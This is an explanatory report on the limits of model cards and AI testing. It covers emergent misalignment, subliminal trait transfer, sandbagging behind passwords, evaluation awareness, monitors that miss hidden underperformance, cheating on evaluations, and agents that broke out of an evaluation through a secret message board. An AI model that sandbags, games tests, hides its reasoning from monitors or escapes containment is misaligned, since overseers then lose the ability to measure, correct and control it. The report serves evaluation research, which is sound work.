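Even a complete description of a small, specialised training set may not let a reader predict its effects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers named this effect *emergent misalignment*.

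Betley's team also ran a control with the same insecure code, in which the user requested the code for teaching. Most of the effect disappeared, so the content of the code alone couldn't explain the change, and the apparent intention behind it seemed to matter.

The change was mainly in propensity, since GPT-4o could presumably have written hostile answers all along. It still affects what a model card can cover, because a customer who fine-tunes a model on a narrow task has a version that the developer never tested, and that version may behave differently in areas unrelated to the task.

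The replications are mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the result in GPT-4o. They then tried 12 open models from four families, with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, and evaluated more than a million responses. Only two models became misaligned consistently when they repeated the training with different random starting points. Larger models were more susceptible. In a second set of experiments, on medical data, the correlation between size and susceptibility was 0.90, and stopping the training earlier avoided the spread of untruthful answers in 67% of cases.

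Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the effect is an avoidable result of training for too long. This helps developers who know to check for it, but it is less reassuring to readers of a model card, who would need to know when training stopped and are probably reading about a large model.

Later results for the teaching control are less clear. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Dickson on open models, in which misalignment after training on insecure code was well under 1%, but still about ten times the rate in the original models. Models trained on the teaching version were also significantly more misaligned than the originals. In the 2026 paper's own ratings, neither version was clearly worse than the other.

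The same paper cites an experiment by Tice and colleagues that compared models pretrained on four sets of data. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from general text.) Emergent misalignment appeared after narrow fine-tuning in all four models, including the one that had been best behaved beforehand. A reassuring description of pretraining is therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave after fine-tuning.

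Measurements of the model itself may be more informative. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded the activity inside models as the models read the test questions, before any narrow fine-tuning. This activity predicted, to some extent, how well the fine-tuned model would do on individual questions. Only the developer can take such measurements on a closed model.

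The original finding holds for GPT-4o, and the effect occurs in some other models, but the 2026 evidence doesn't support treating it as a general law of fine-tuning.

### Traits passed on through numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output containing anything but numbers and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's.

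A person checking the lists would have found only numbers and could not have guessed that they would pass the teacher's trait to the student. The effect is relevant to current model cards because Anthropic, for example, discloses that it trains on synthetic data from other models, in a short description that doesn't name those models or give their traits. Cloud's team did not see the transfer when teacher and student came from different base models, so synthetic data from an unrelated model is probably less of a concern.

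Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, examined when the effect occurs. LoRA is a cheap method of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

*W*₀ is the table of original weights, and *B* and *A* are two much thinner tables whose product has the same shape. The rank *r* sets how thin they are, and *α* controls how strongly their product is added to *W*₀. If *W*₀ had 4,096 rows and columns, it would hold about 16.8 million numbers, while *B* and *A* at rank 8 would together hold 65,536.

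The researchers generated 10,000 lists for each experiment and asked each student 50 questions, 100 times each. Before fine-tuning, the open model Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on lists from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in 1.2% of answers at LoRA rank 1, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the animal preferences didn't transfer.

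The result also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student was trained at rank 8 with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves 97.9% of the time when tested with the same prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt, and 0.9% with Qwen's usual one. A tester who used Qwen's usual prompt could easily have missed the behavior.

The basic effect has held up, and Nief and colleagues found it for more animals than Cloud's team had in open models. It is also fragile, since they saw it in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1, and it depended on settings that model cards don't normally include. Their title is still a little too strong, because Cloud's most consistent results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose the method that service uses, so nobody outside the company can check whether LoRA explains those results.

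### When a training description is useful

A training description is most useful for deciding what to test. If a developer says it deliberately trained a model to do something, a reader should add that capability to the table and look for a test result. Side effects of the training may deserve a row too. For example, OpenAI trained Astra to resist an automated attacker, so it would be reasonable to ask whether Astra also became better at writing such attacks, though the description doesn't establish that it did.

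A statement that the developer did not train for a skill is weaker evidence than a statement that it did. It may lead a reader to expect less skill than in a model that had such training, as with Opus 5 and Mythos 5. It isn't a reason to skip the test, because the skill may have come from general improvement or from small amounts of relevant data that nobody noticed.

Filtering the training data can give a stronger reason to doubt that a model has a capability, as long as the claim is about a specific body of knowledge. The developer should state which subject the filter targeted, how much it removed and how many relevant documents it missed. The same filter should have covered later training data, since a few hundred good papers in the final stage might undo some of its effect. Ideally the developer would also compare the model with an unfiltered one, but few companies will train a large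 model twice for this purpose, so a smaller pair of models would be a reasonable substitute. Without any of this, the statement "We filtered our data" should hardly change *p* in the earlier formula.

Even when the filter is well documented, the subject is better split into two rows of the table, one for what the model knows unaided and one for what it can do with documents or a search tool. The filter is evidence only for the first row, so the second stays marked "not tested" until somebody runs the test. The second row is usually the one that matters to customers, because most of them can give a current model documents.

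## Rare, triggered and concealed behaviour

Running a missing test doesn't guarantee that the behaviour will appear. It may be rare, it may depend on a circumstance the testers never reproduced, or the model may hide it. More tests help a lot when the behaviour is rare, but they help little when the circumstance is missing and may not help at all when the model is hiding the behaviour.

### What 300 clean tests prove

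Suppose testers run 300 independent tests and never see a certain failure. If the failure occurs at a rate of *r* per test, the probability of 300 clean tests is (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰. A high rate would make that very unlikely, so we can ask which rate would produce a clean run only 5% of the time. For *n* tests,

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a failure never appears in n tests, the *rule of three* puts the upper limit on its rate at about 3/n with 95% confidence, where 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996) rounded up. After 300 tests without a failure, testers can therefore rule out rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. A rate of 1% would produce 10,000 failures in a million uses.

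| Clean tests | Highest rate still possible | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The last column gives an upper limit rather than a forecast, and the true number may be zero. "95% confidence" means that a failure with a rate above the limit would have appeared in at least 95% of such test runs. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this model's rate is below the limit.

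Released models do have failures this rare. Anthropic reports in its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 that monitoring of the model's use inside the company caught occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. Together they occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At that rate, a set of 300 tests would show no such attempts at least 97% of the time. OpenAI counted 17 false data labels from Astra in 10,000 runs, which is a higher rate, but 300 runs would still have had about a 60% chance of showing none.

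The rule also has conditions that are easy to break. If testers ask ten questions 30 times each, they learn much less about other questions than about those ten. The grader must also recognise failures. If it catches only half of them, the limit doubles, so 300 apparently clean tests leave a rate of up to 2% possible. The tests must also resemble the model's real use.

### Forecasting from near misses

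A test that finds no dangerous behaviour contains more information than a count of zero failures. A model that refuses a dangerous request once might comply once in 10,000 attempts at the same request, and a tester who measures that probability learns something a single refusal would not show.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used the *elicitation probabilities* of queries to predict failures at a scale they hadn't tested. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Testers can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query or, with less computation, by reading off the probability that the model assigns to a particular answer. Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of queries will usually include some with even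 higher ones.

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with things like record floods. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. For large *n*, the team expected

$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

They estimated *C* and *k* from the ten highest probabilities in a small test set, then extended the curve to larger values of *n*.

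Suppose the worst query in 100 succeeds one time in a million, and the worst in 1,000 succeeds one time in 10,000. The power of ten has fallen by a third, from six to four. If it falls by a third again with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst query in 10,000 succeeds about one time in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one time in 60. A developer who had tested 1,000 queries and seen only refusals would have good reason to worry.

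To check the method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small subsets and compared them with the results for much larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all combinations of models and sample sizes, forecasts were that close 72% of the time.

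Most forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the rest could be badly wrong, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. The probabilities were mostly tiny, so the errors were small in absolute terms. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the queries instead of just the worst ten, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are the worse mistake because they make a developer think the model is safer than it is.

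Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is a rough proxy for whether the model would give useful instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The researchers also tested ordinary use, with 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude different jobs and personalities. It then answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. When no prompt in the small sample had made the unwanted answer the more likely one, the forecasts for the worst prompt were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the simpler method. That is a fairly modest improvement, and multiple-choice answers may not predict what a model would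 do with real tools.

A deployment can also be risky even if no single query is dangerous. If every query has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, a million queries will produce about ten harmful answers.

The method is promising for developers, who can sample a model cheaply and at length. But it has been checked only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, and popular models answer billions. Jones and colleagues also assumed that the test queries and the real ones came from the same source. They acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people find new uses for a model, but they didn't study how accurate the forecasts are when that happens.

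### When tests and use differ

A *trigger* is an input or circumstance that switches on behaviour the model doesn't otherwise show. If the trigger is much more common in use than in testing, the upper limit that the rule of three gives for the behaviour's rate can be too low.

Imagine a trigger that occurs once in a million test inputs but once in a thousand real ones. The probability that 10,000 tests include it at least once is

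$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000}\approx 0.01$$

so the testers have about a 1% chance of meeting it. A million uses will meet it about 1,000 times. After 10,000 clean tests, the rule of three would allow a rate of at most 0.03%, or 300 failures in a million uses. If the trigger always works, the real number is more than three times that limit. The testers made no mistake in their arithmetic, and the behaviour really is that rare among the inputs they used.

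Tests can miss a behaviour even when nobody has planted a trigger. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that is tested in very little snow and then bought by someone in a snowy region. A behaviour can also depend on the system prompt. In the experiments on subliminal learning, the same student model mentioned wolves in nearly every answer under one system prompt and almost never under another.

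When testers know the circumstance, they can analyse it separately. Suppose three of 10,000 driving tests took place in snow, and all three went well. The shortcut is too crude for so few tests, but by the exact formula, the failure rate in snow could still be as high as 63%. Three hundred clean tests in snow would lower that limit to 1%. A company that plans to use a model in Hungarian, or with its own system prompt and tools, should therefore ask how many of the tests were done under those conditions, because that number is much more useful than the report's total.

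The best way to test for circumstances that nobody has thought of is to draw test inputs from real use. Jones and colleagues suggest using records of past queries or a small trial release, though neither covers uses that people invent later.

### The limits of testing from outside

Srivastava's preprint, published in February 2026, asks how wrong a tester could be in the worst case. The tester sees only the model's outputs (a *black-box* evaluation) and tries to estimate how much harm the model will cause in use. For a tester who draws inputs at random from a fixed set, the result is

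$$\text{expected error} \;\ge\; \frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

Here *ε* is the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, *δ* is the share of real inputs that contain it, and *m* is the number of tests. *L*, between 0 and 1, is how much worse the model behaves when the trigger is present.

The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that differs from it only when the trigger appears. If no test contains the trigger, the two models give the same results, so any risk estimate based on those results must be the same for both. Their true risks differ by *δL*, so the estimate must be off by at least *δL*/2 for at least one of them.

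With the numbers from the earlier example and *L* = 1, the error for at least one of the two models is about 0.00025 or more, or 250 failures per million uses. If every real input contained the trigger, the error would be about 25 percentage points after the same 10,000 tests.

If a trigger appears in a fraction *ε* of test inputs, a tester needs 1/*ε* tests on average to encounter it once and, by the rule of three, about 3/*ε* for a 95% chance of encountering it. For a trigger that appears once in 1,000 inputs, Srivastava puts the number needed for that 95% chance at 2,996 tests. A trigger that appears once in a million inputs would need about three million.

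Good testers don't draw questions at random, of course. They follow up on strange answers. Srivastava has a result for them too, but it is much weaker than the abstract makes it sound. The guaranteed error is

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon)$$

which contains the small *ε* and not the larger *δ*. In the same example, that comes to about one failure in four million uses, too little to worry most people. The reason is that in this proof the trigger is, on average, just as rare in use as in testing.

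Srivastava can show a large error for testers who adapt only by assuming that whoever supplies the real inputs holds secret information the testers lack. Then, under standard but unproven assumptions from cryptography, testers with realistic computing power could hardly do better than guess.

All of these are worst cases. The proofs assume that the unsafe model behaves exactly like the safe one until the trigger appears, and completely differently afterwards. Srivastava states that this doesn't imply that ordinary trained models are like that. A real model might well give some sign of the behaviour on inputs that only resemble the trigger, and a curious tester could follow it up. (The preprint is also uneven. One proof, about looking inside a model, includes a failed calculation followed by a corrected result.)

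The first result still shows that passing many tests doesn't mean a model will rarely fail in use. The tests limit that failure rate only if their inputs resemble real ones, which the tests alone can't establish. A report should therefore state where its test inputs came from.

### Models that hide an ability behind a password

Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming in a test, is an extreme case of triggered behaviour. If a model shows an ability only when nothing suggests a test, that condition is almost always met in use but almost never in testing.

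To sandbag selectively, a model would normally need *evaluation awareness*, the ability to detect that it is being tested. A model can have this awareness without sandbagging.

A model might sandbag to serve some aim of its own, but its developer could also be the cause. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that this could happen by accident. Training meant to remove dangerous knowledge may only suppress it, and training a model not to refuse may teach it to fail tasks without openly refusing them. A dishonest developer could also make a model sandbag on purpose, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions.

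Researchers have few natural examples of hidden abilities to study, so they create their own. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The researchers could use the password to check that the ability was still there. They then tried to recover it without the password, as an outside tester would have to.

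Under one definition, a model *possesses* a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt that supplies the capability doesn't count. For example, a prompt that includes a French dictionary doesn't show that the model could already translate French words. The capability is *hidden* from a tester who knows no prompt that brings it out.

Fine-tuning recovered most of the hidden performance with few examples. For coding and mathematics problems, one good worked example was often enough. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a model learns less from the letter of a right answer than from a full solution. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked performance on other kinds, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password.

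When the examples came from a weaker model that was often wrong, the locked models improved but stayed below their full ability, however many examples they received. On a task that involved explaining errors in code, even the reference answers didn't fully restore the models' performance. When the testers had only poor examples but could recognise good answers, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the ability, unless the examples were too poor.

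These were small models by today's standards, and the researchers had planted the behaviour. The experiments show that fine-tuning can undo one kind of concealment, but not how common concealment is in released models.

### A game with five models

Testers can recover a hidden ability more easily when they already know it is there. In late 2025, Taylor's team, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, published a harder experiment. The testers didn't know which models were hiding abilities.

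A red team prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tasks. One model, Cedar, underperformed on many tasks, and another, Oak, on only one, a set of capture-the-flag hacking exercises. Both had passwords that restored their performance. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were not sandbagging, but the red team had given two of them odd, harmless habits to mislead the blue team.

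In the first phase, the blue team could read transcripts, change prompts and use *probes*, small classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. After working for up to 160 hours, the team classified only Oak correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and was confident that Cedar was the only one of the five fit for release.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could train the models. It now caught Cedar and cleared Maple, but changed its answer on Oak from right to wrong. It got two of five answers right, compared with an average of 2.5 for random guessing.

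| Method | Cedar and Oak (sandbagging) | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Nothing suspicious in Cedar, some odd failures in Oak | Many false alarms |
| Changing the prompt | Little effect on Cedar, a gain of 8 points for Oak | Often gained as much as Cedar or more |
| Probes for deception | Correct signal for Cedar, none for Oak | False alarms |
| Training on one correct example of the same task | Restored full performance in both | Some gains, such as 10 points for Baobab on science questions |
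| Training on other tasks | Worked for Cedar, not for Oak | Gains in a model known to be harmless |
| Training not to refuse | No gains | No gains |

The blue team ran out of time before it could train Oak on hacking exercises, so that result comes from work after the game. In that later work, Taylor and colleagues tried several other methods, including adding random noise to the models' weights. Some looked promising, but the researchers already knew the answers.

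Yew is the most useful case for readers of model cards. It was a copy of a small model that the blue team knew and trusted, padded to look larger. The blue team was 95% confident that Yew was sandbagging, mainly because it did worse than a model of its apparent size should. That figure is probably exaggerated, because the rules rewarded high confidence. An unexpectedly low score is a reason to ask questions, but sometimes the model is weaker than it looks.

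The game doesn't provide reliable error rates because it had only one blue team and two sandbagging models, both made from the same Llama model. In an earlier trial with simpler models, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms.

### Why the short-term advice is to train

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train a model on the dangerous task itself before they measure its ability. The blue team couldn't tell whether low scores came from sandbagging or from ordinary weak elicitation, but developers don't need to know this to judge how dangerous a model is, because training on the task can correct both. Baobab's 10-point gain was a false alarm for sandbagging, but the higher score was a better measure of what Baobab could do.

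Training can also raise a model's score beyond the ability it had concealed. Training on one example raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 points, though the password raised it by only 13. In a test using noughts and crosses, the opponent always made the same moves, so a model could win by copying the example. A developer who reports a score after training should state what the examples were and whether they revealed the answers.

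The advice has limits for the strongest models. The blue team's examples came from a stronger model, which the developer of the world's best model would not have. For open-ended research, there may be no correct example to give. Training on another model's examples could also disrupt how a reasoning model works through problems. Reinforcement learning could replace the examples, but only if someone can judge the answers, and a model could prevent this from working by never producing a good answer to reward.

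Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for its own reasons. Such a model might perform well whenever it seemed to be in training and keep underperforming elsewhere.

In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) argues that part of the problem can't be solved by observing behaviour alone. A model that can make every distinction the tester can, and more, can always answer as though it made fewer. But a model that makes fewer distinctions than the tester can't pretend to make more, because it gives the same answer in two situations that the tester knows to be different. Tests can therefore establish a minimum for what a model can distinguish but never a maximum, and observing behaviour can't expose a model that exactly imitates a weaker one.

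That is nearly true by definition, since an exact imitation leaves no difference to observe. It is harder to know whether a real model could imitate a weaker one exactly, and the theory assumes that it can compute the necessary answers. The theory also treats a fine-tuned model as a different model, so the success of training in the game doesn't contradict it. Mahran reasonably concludes that a developer who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model wasn't concealing it during the tests.

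### What the cards of 2026 report

Developers now treat evaluation awareness as a standard topic. Anthropic (2026) included it in the February alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, alongside the model's capability for sabotage. In the June card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model voiced evaluation awareness significantly more often than earlier models. In the Mythos 5 card, also from June, Anthropic describes the rates of awareness of being tested and reasoning about being graded as "significant, and not always verbalized".

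OpenAI's card for Astra reports that the model voiced awareness in 50.6% of Apollo's samples at maximum effort. If models are sometimes aware without mentioning it, this figure is only a lower bound on how often the model was aware.

Awareness of being tested also reduces the number of tests that count. Suppose a model never misbehaves in 1,000 tests but says in 506 of them that it is being tested. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the misbehaviour rate for the full set. If we discard the 506 because the model may have behaved well only because it was being tested, the limit rises to 0.6%. Even that is too low if the model was aware in some of the other 494 but didn't mention it. The tests in which a model notices nothing may also differ in kind from the rest.

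Developers have some reasons to believe their models aren't sandbagging. Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5 inside the company found no sandbagging, and the model scored better on its automated behavioural audit than Anthropic's other recent models. A model that nobody has trained to underperform would probably have to reason about when and how to do it, and that reasoning might be visible. Taylor and colleagues thought in 2025 that the models of the time would probably not sandbag undetectably without special training, though the researchers could give no strong assurance.

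*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong post, also questions how much such checks can find. It praises the card's honesty about its limits but argues that the card underestimates evaluation awareness, and that monitors can't catch reasoning that never appears in the text. It adds that most of the evaluators came from the same family of models as Opus 4.8, so they might share its blind spots. The post claims that some of the verdicts are too confident, not that the model is unsafe.

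Greenblatt and Roger raised a different doubt in 2024, when both worked at Redwood Research, a group that studies how to stay safe with untrustworthy models. They and their co-authors warned that fine-tuning may become unreliable once a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people who write the training examples. Current models may already be near that point on some tasks.

In tests reported in Astra's card, the monitor caught under 11% of cases where testers had instructed Astra to underperform and hide it. This shows that Astra can hide underperformance when instructed, but it isn't evidence that Astra does so unprompted. The result still makes the optimistic view harder to hold, because the absence of flags, at least from a monitor like that one, can be weak evidence that a model isn't deliberately underperforming.

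The earlier formula for failed tests can show how much all this should matter. Let *w* be the probability that weak elicitation makes a test miss a capability, and *s* the probability that a capable model would sandbag on it without anyone noticing. Then

$$m = w + (1-w)\,s$$

If the odds are again even and the test is thorough (*w* = 0.1), a failed test leaves a 9% probability that the model has the capability when sandbagging is impossible. That probability rises only to 13% if *s* is 0.05, but it reaches 35% if *s* is 0.5, so the thorough test loses much of its value.

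The published evidence gives no reason to put *s* anywhere near 0.5 for models already released. In the password and auditing experiments, the models sandbagged because researchers had trained them to, whereas released models have been shown to often detect tests and to be able to underperform when told to. But nobody has measured *s*, and it could vary from one model to the next.

A developer could make its assurances more informative by planting known cases of sandbagging and reporting how many its monitor caught. A report of "no instances found" would be good evidence that the model wasn't sandbagging if the monitor had caught 95 of 100 planted cases, but almost no evidence if it had caught only ten.

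## Looking for capabilities that nobody listed, before and after release

Every test discussed so far looks for a capability that somebody named in advance. Even a developer that reliably catches sandbagging learns only about the tasks it chose to run. To find other capabilities, people or programs have to search without a fixed target, and after release somebody has to notice what users and outside testers find.

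### Giving experts and agents a free hand

The simplest method is to let experts try whatever occurs to them with the model, as OpenAI did with more than 50 experts before it released GPT-4. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, written for a hypothetical developer, includes tests for known dangers. It also includes exploratory evaluation and open-ended red-teaming (experts trying to make a system do something harmful or unexpected), which are meant to discover risks that nobody foresaw.

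Testers can also let the model explore on its own. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform to see what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. An ordinary benchmark would not have tested for any of these abilities.

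Testers may also find unlisted capabilities by reading the records of tests they have already run. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats successfully gets the same score as one that solves the task, so testers have to check what the model did.

Open-ended testing has no natural end, but statistics offers a rough guide to when a team has found most of what it is going to find. Good–Turing estimation, which I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, puts the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind at

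$$P(\text{new}) \approx \frac{n_1}{N}$$

where *N* is the number of observations so far and *n*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If testers have recorded 200 surprising behaviours and 30 kinds have appeared only once, the chance is about 15%, and they should carry on. If it falls to 1%, the same people using the same methods probably won't find much more. The estimate doesn't cover what a different team would find. A group of chemists could reach 1% without ever connecting the model to a drone.

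### One model inventing tasks for another

Experts are expensive and can try only a limited number of things. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) used a language model to search for capabilities instead. One model, the "scientist", generates tasks for another, the "subject", and the same model can serve as both.

The program keeps an archive of tasks, starting with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting. The scientist sees a random sample from the archive and proposes a new family of tasks, written as computer code with instructions and a scoring rule. It checks how easily the subject solves them and adjusts the difficulty. It then compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and keeps it only if it is "interestingly new". The subject attempts each remaining task several times. Consistent success counts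 as a discovered capability, and consistent failure counts as a failure mode. The program then starts the next round.

After 5,000 rounds with GPT-4o in both roles, the archive held 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, at about ten cents per task. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers couldn't find online, but it failed to make three simple changes to a sentence, leaving "dog" where the instructions asked for "cat".

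The search was far from exhausted, since about 20% of the proposals were still new at the end, compared with 27% over the whole run. The results also depended heavily on which model served as the scientist. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 invented the tasks for GPT-4o, it produced 2,873 new ones in 46 groups, including odder ideas such as designing a language for a species that navigates by echoes. Some of that increase may come from a looser standard, because the scientist also decides what counts as new.

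Lu and colleagues checked for false alarms by asking people to rate the tasks and answers. The raters considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The agreement between the automatic scoring and the human ratings had an F1 score of 0.86, where

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

*TP* is the number of answers that both the program and the people accepted, *FP* the number that only the program accepted, and *FN* the number that only the people accepted. Since *FP* was larger than *FN*, people must have rejected more than 14% of the answers that the program accepted. Agreement was lowest on the tasks that people rated very difficult, which are the tasks most likely to reveal an unexpected capability.

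One of the paper's highlights looks like a false alarm. The task gives the front, side and top views of a solid and asks for a description of it. Read literally, the front view shows a square 4 units high with a triangle 3 units high on top, for a total height of 7, but the side view gives a total height of 5, so no solid fits both. GPT-4o confidently described a pyramid, and the paper presents this as surprisingly good spatial reasoning.

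The experiments covered only short text tasks, so they couldn't have revealed a skill that takes hours of work with tools. Lu and colleagues recommend the method as a supplement to existing tests, which seems right. A person should repeat any important discovery before it goes into a report. Current evaluations use related techniques for narrower purposes. In AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, for example, other language models simulated everything Astra could reach, but AISI had already chosen what kind of misconduct to look for.

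### Looking inside the model

All of these methods depend on the model showing the capability at some point. An audit of a model's internals also examines the activity inside the network, so it could in principle find something that the model's answers never reveal.

In 2025, Anthropic published a trial of such audits, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The company trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to investigate without telling them the aim. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. The successful teams also had the training data, so their success can't be credited entirely to tools for reading the model's internals. They were looking for an aim, and an untested skill might be harder to find.

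Audits of a model's internals also produce false alarms. In the sandbagging game, the probes missed Oak and raised suspicions about harmless models. A probe is trained on examples of what it should detect, so it has some of the same limits as a fixed list of tests.

Outsiders have had little chance to audit the internals of commercial models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet piloted full access to a closed model's internals (*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). In the Astra card, OpenAI says it is investigating alternatives, including monitoring internal activity, because Astra's written reasoning has become a less reliable guide to its misbehaviour. For now, any audit of internals in a system card is probably the developer's own work.

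### What access outside testers need

Outside testers bring their own ideas about what to look for, but the developer decides which methods they can use. Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels (AL1 to AL3) to make these arrangements easier to describe and compare. Each higher level includes everything in the one below it.

| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
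|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask it questions and read its chain of thought; try checkpoints and helpful-only versions; switch safety filters on and off | System prompt and tools; which sensitive topics were in the training data; how well the safeguards perform; brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tune it on their own data; change how it selects words; see the probability of each word | Detailed methods of the internal tests; settings used when the model runs | At least 20 business days |
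| AL3 | View and change its internal activity; fine-tune it towards a goal of their own design; examine the safety filters directly | Detailed contents of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

At AL1, testers can find many obvious problems, but they can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Charnock and colleagues note that methods that use only a model's outputs have not reliably found planted triggers. At AL2, testers can use fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities and word probabilities to forecast rare behaviour much more easily.

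Deeper access carries risks for the developer. An outsider can sometimes use the probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture, and a leak from a tester could help attackers bypass the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers or having testers work on site, and they consider AL2 clearly feasible for the large companies. They based the levels on a review of published practice, earlier research and discussions with experts. Nobody has measured how many more capabilities testers find at each level, though evidence that they find more would be the best argument for the extra cost.

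Evaluators often get far less time than the lowest level calls for. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports SecureBio's disclosure that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to assess Astra, but that it received four and reduced the scope of its assessment. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. More time has a drawback, because the developer may keep changing the model while the testers work.

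Testers' independence affects what they choose to investigate and publish. METR has disclosed that it has an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies because it works with their unreleased models and uses their products for free. It says it takes no other payment from them and controls its own research methods. A disclosure like this belongs next to the tester's name in a report, along with the tester's level of access and the number of days they had.

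### Turning incidents into tests

Many more people use a model after release than test it beforehand. Fifty testers working full time for a month might spend 8,000 hours with it, and a million users would reach the same total in about half a minute each. But users rarely record what they find, and safeguards should stop most of them from seeing the most dangerous capabilities. Some of the most informative events of 2026 happened during evaluations that went wrong.

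In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing machine learning models. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board while trying to do well in the evaluation, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR and Redwood published their analyses in August, the same month OpenAI released its own technical report.

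OpenAI then wrote tests for what it had seen and published the results in the Astra card. One test added a honeypot, a tempting target outside the assigned task, to the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark. At maximum reasoning effort and without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never did. In another test, a simulated message board contained instructions to misbehave. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of samples and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged in 27% and followed them in none.

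OpenAI developed the honeypot test after the incident, so no earlier card could have included its results. The Hugging Face case is therefore an example of a missing test, at least for this kind of task, though OpenAI may have looked for related behaviour in other ways. OpenAI cautions that Astra's zero result is limited evidence about other tasks, because the test involved only two planted services.

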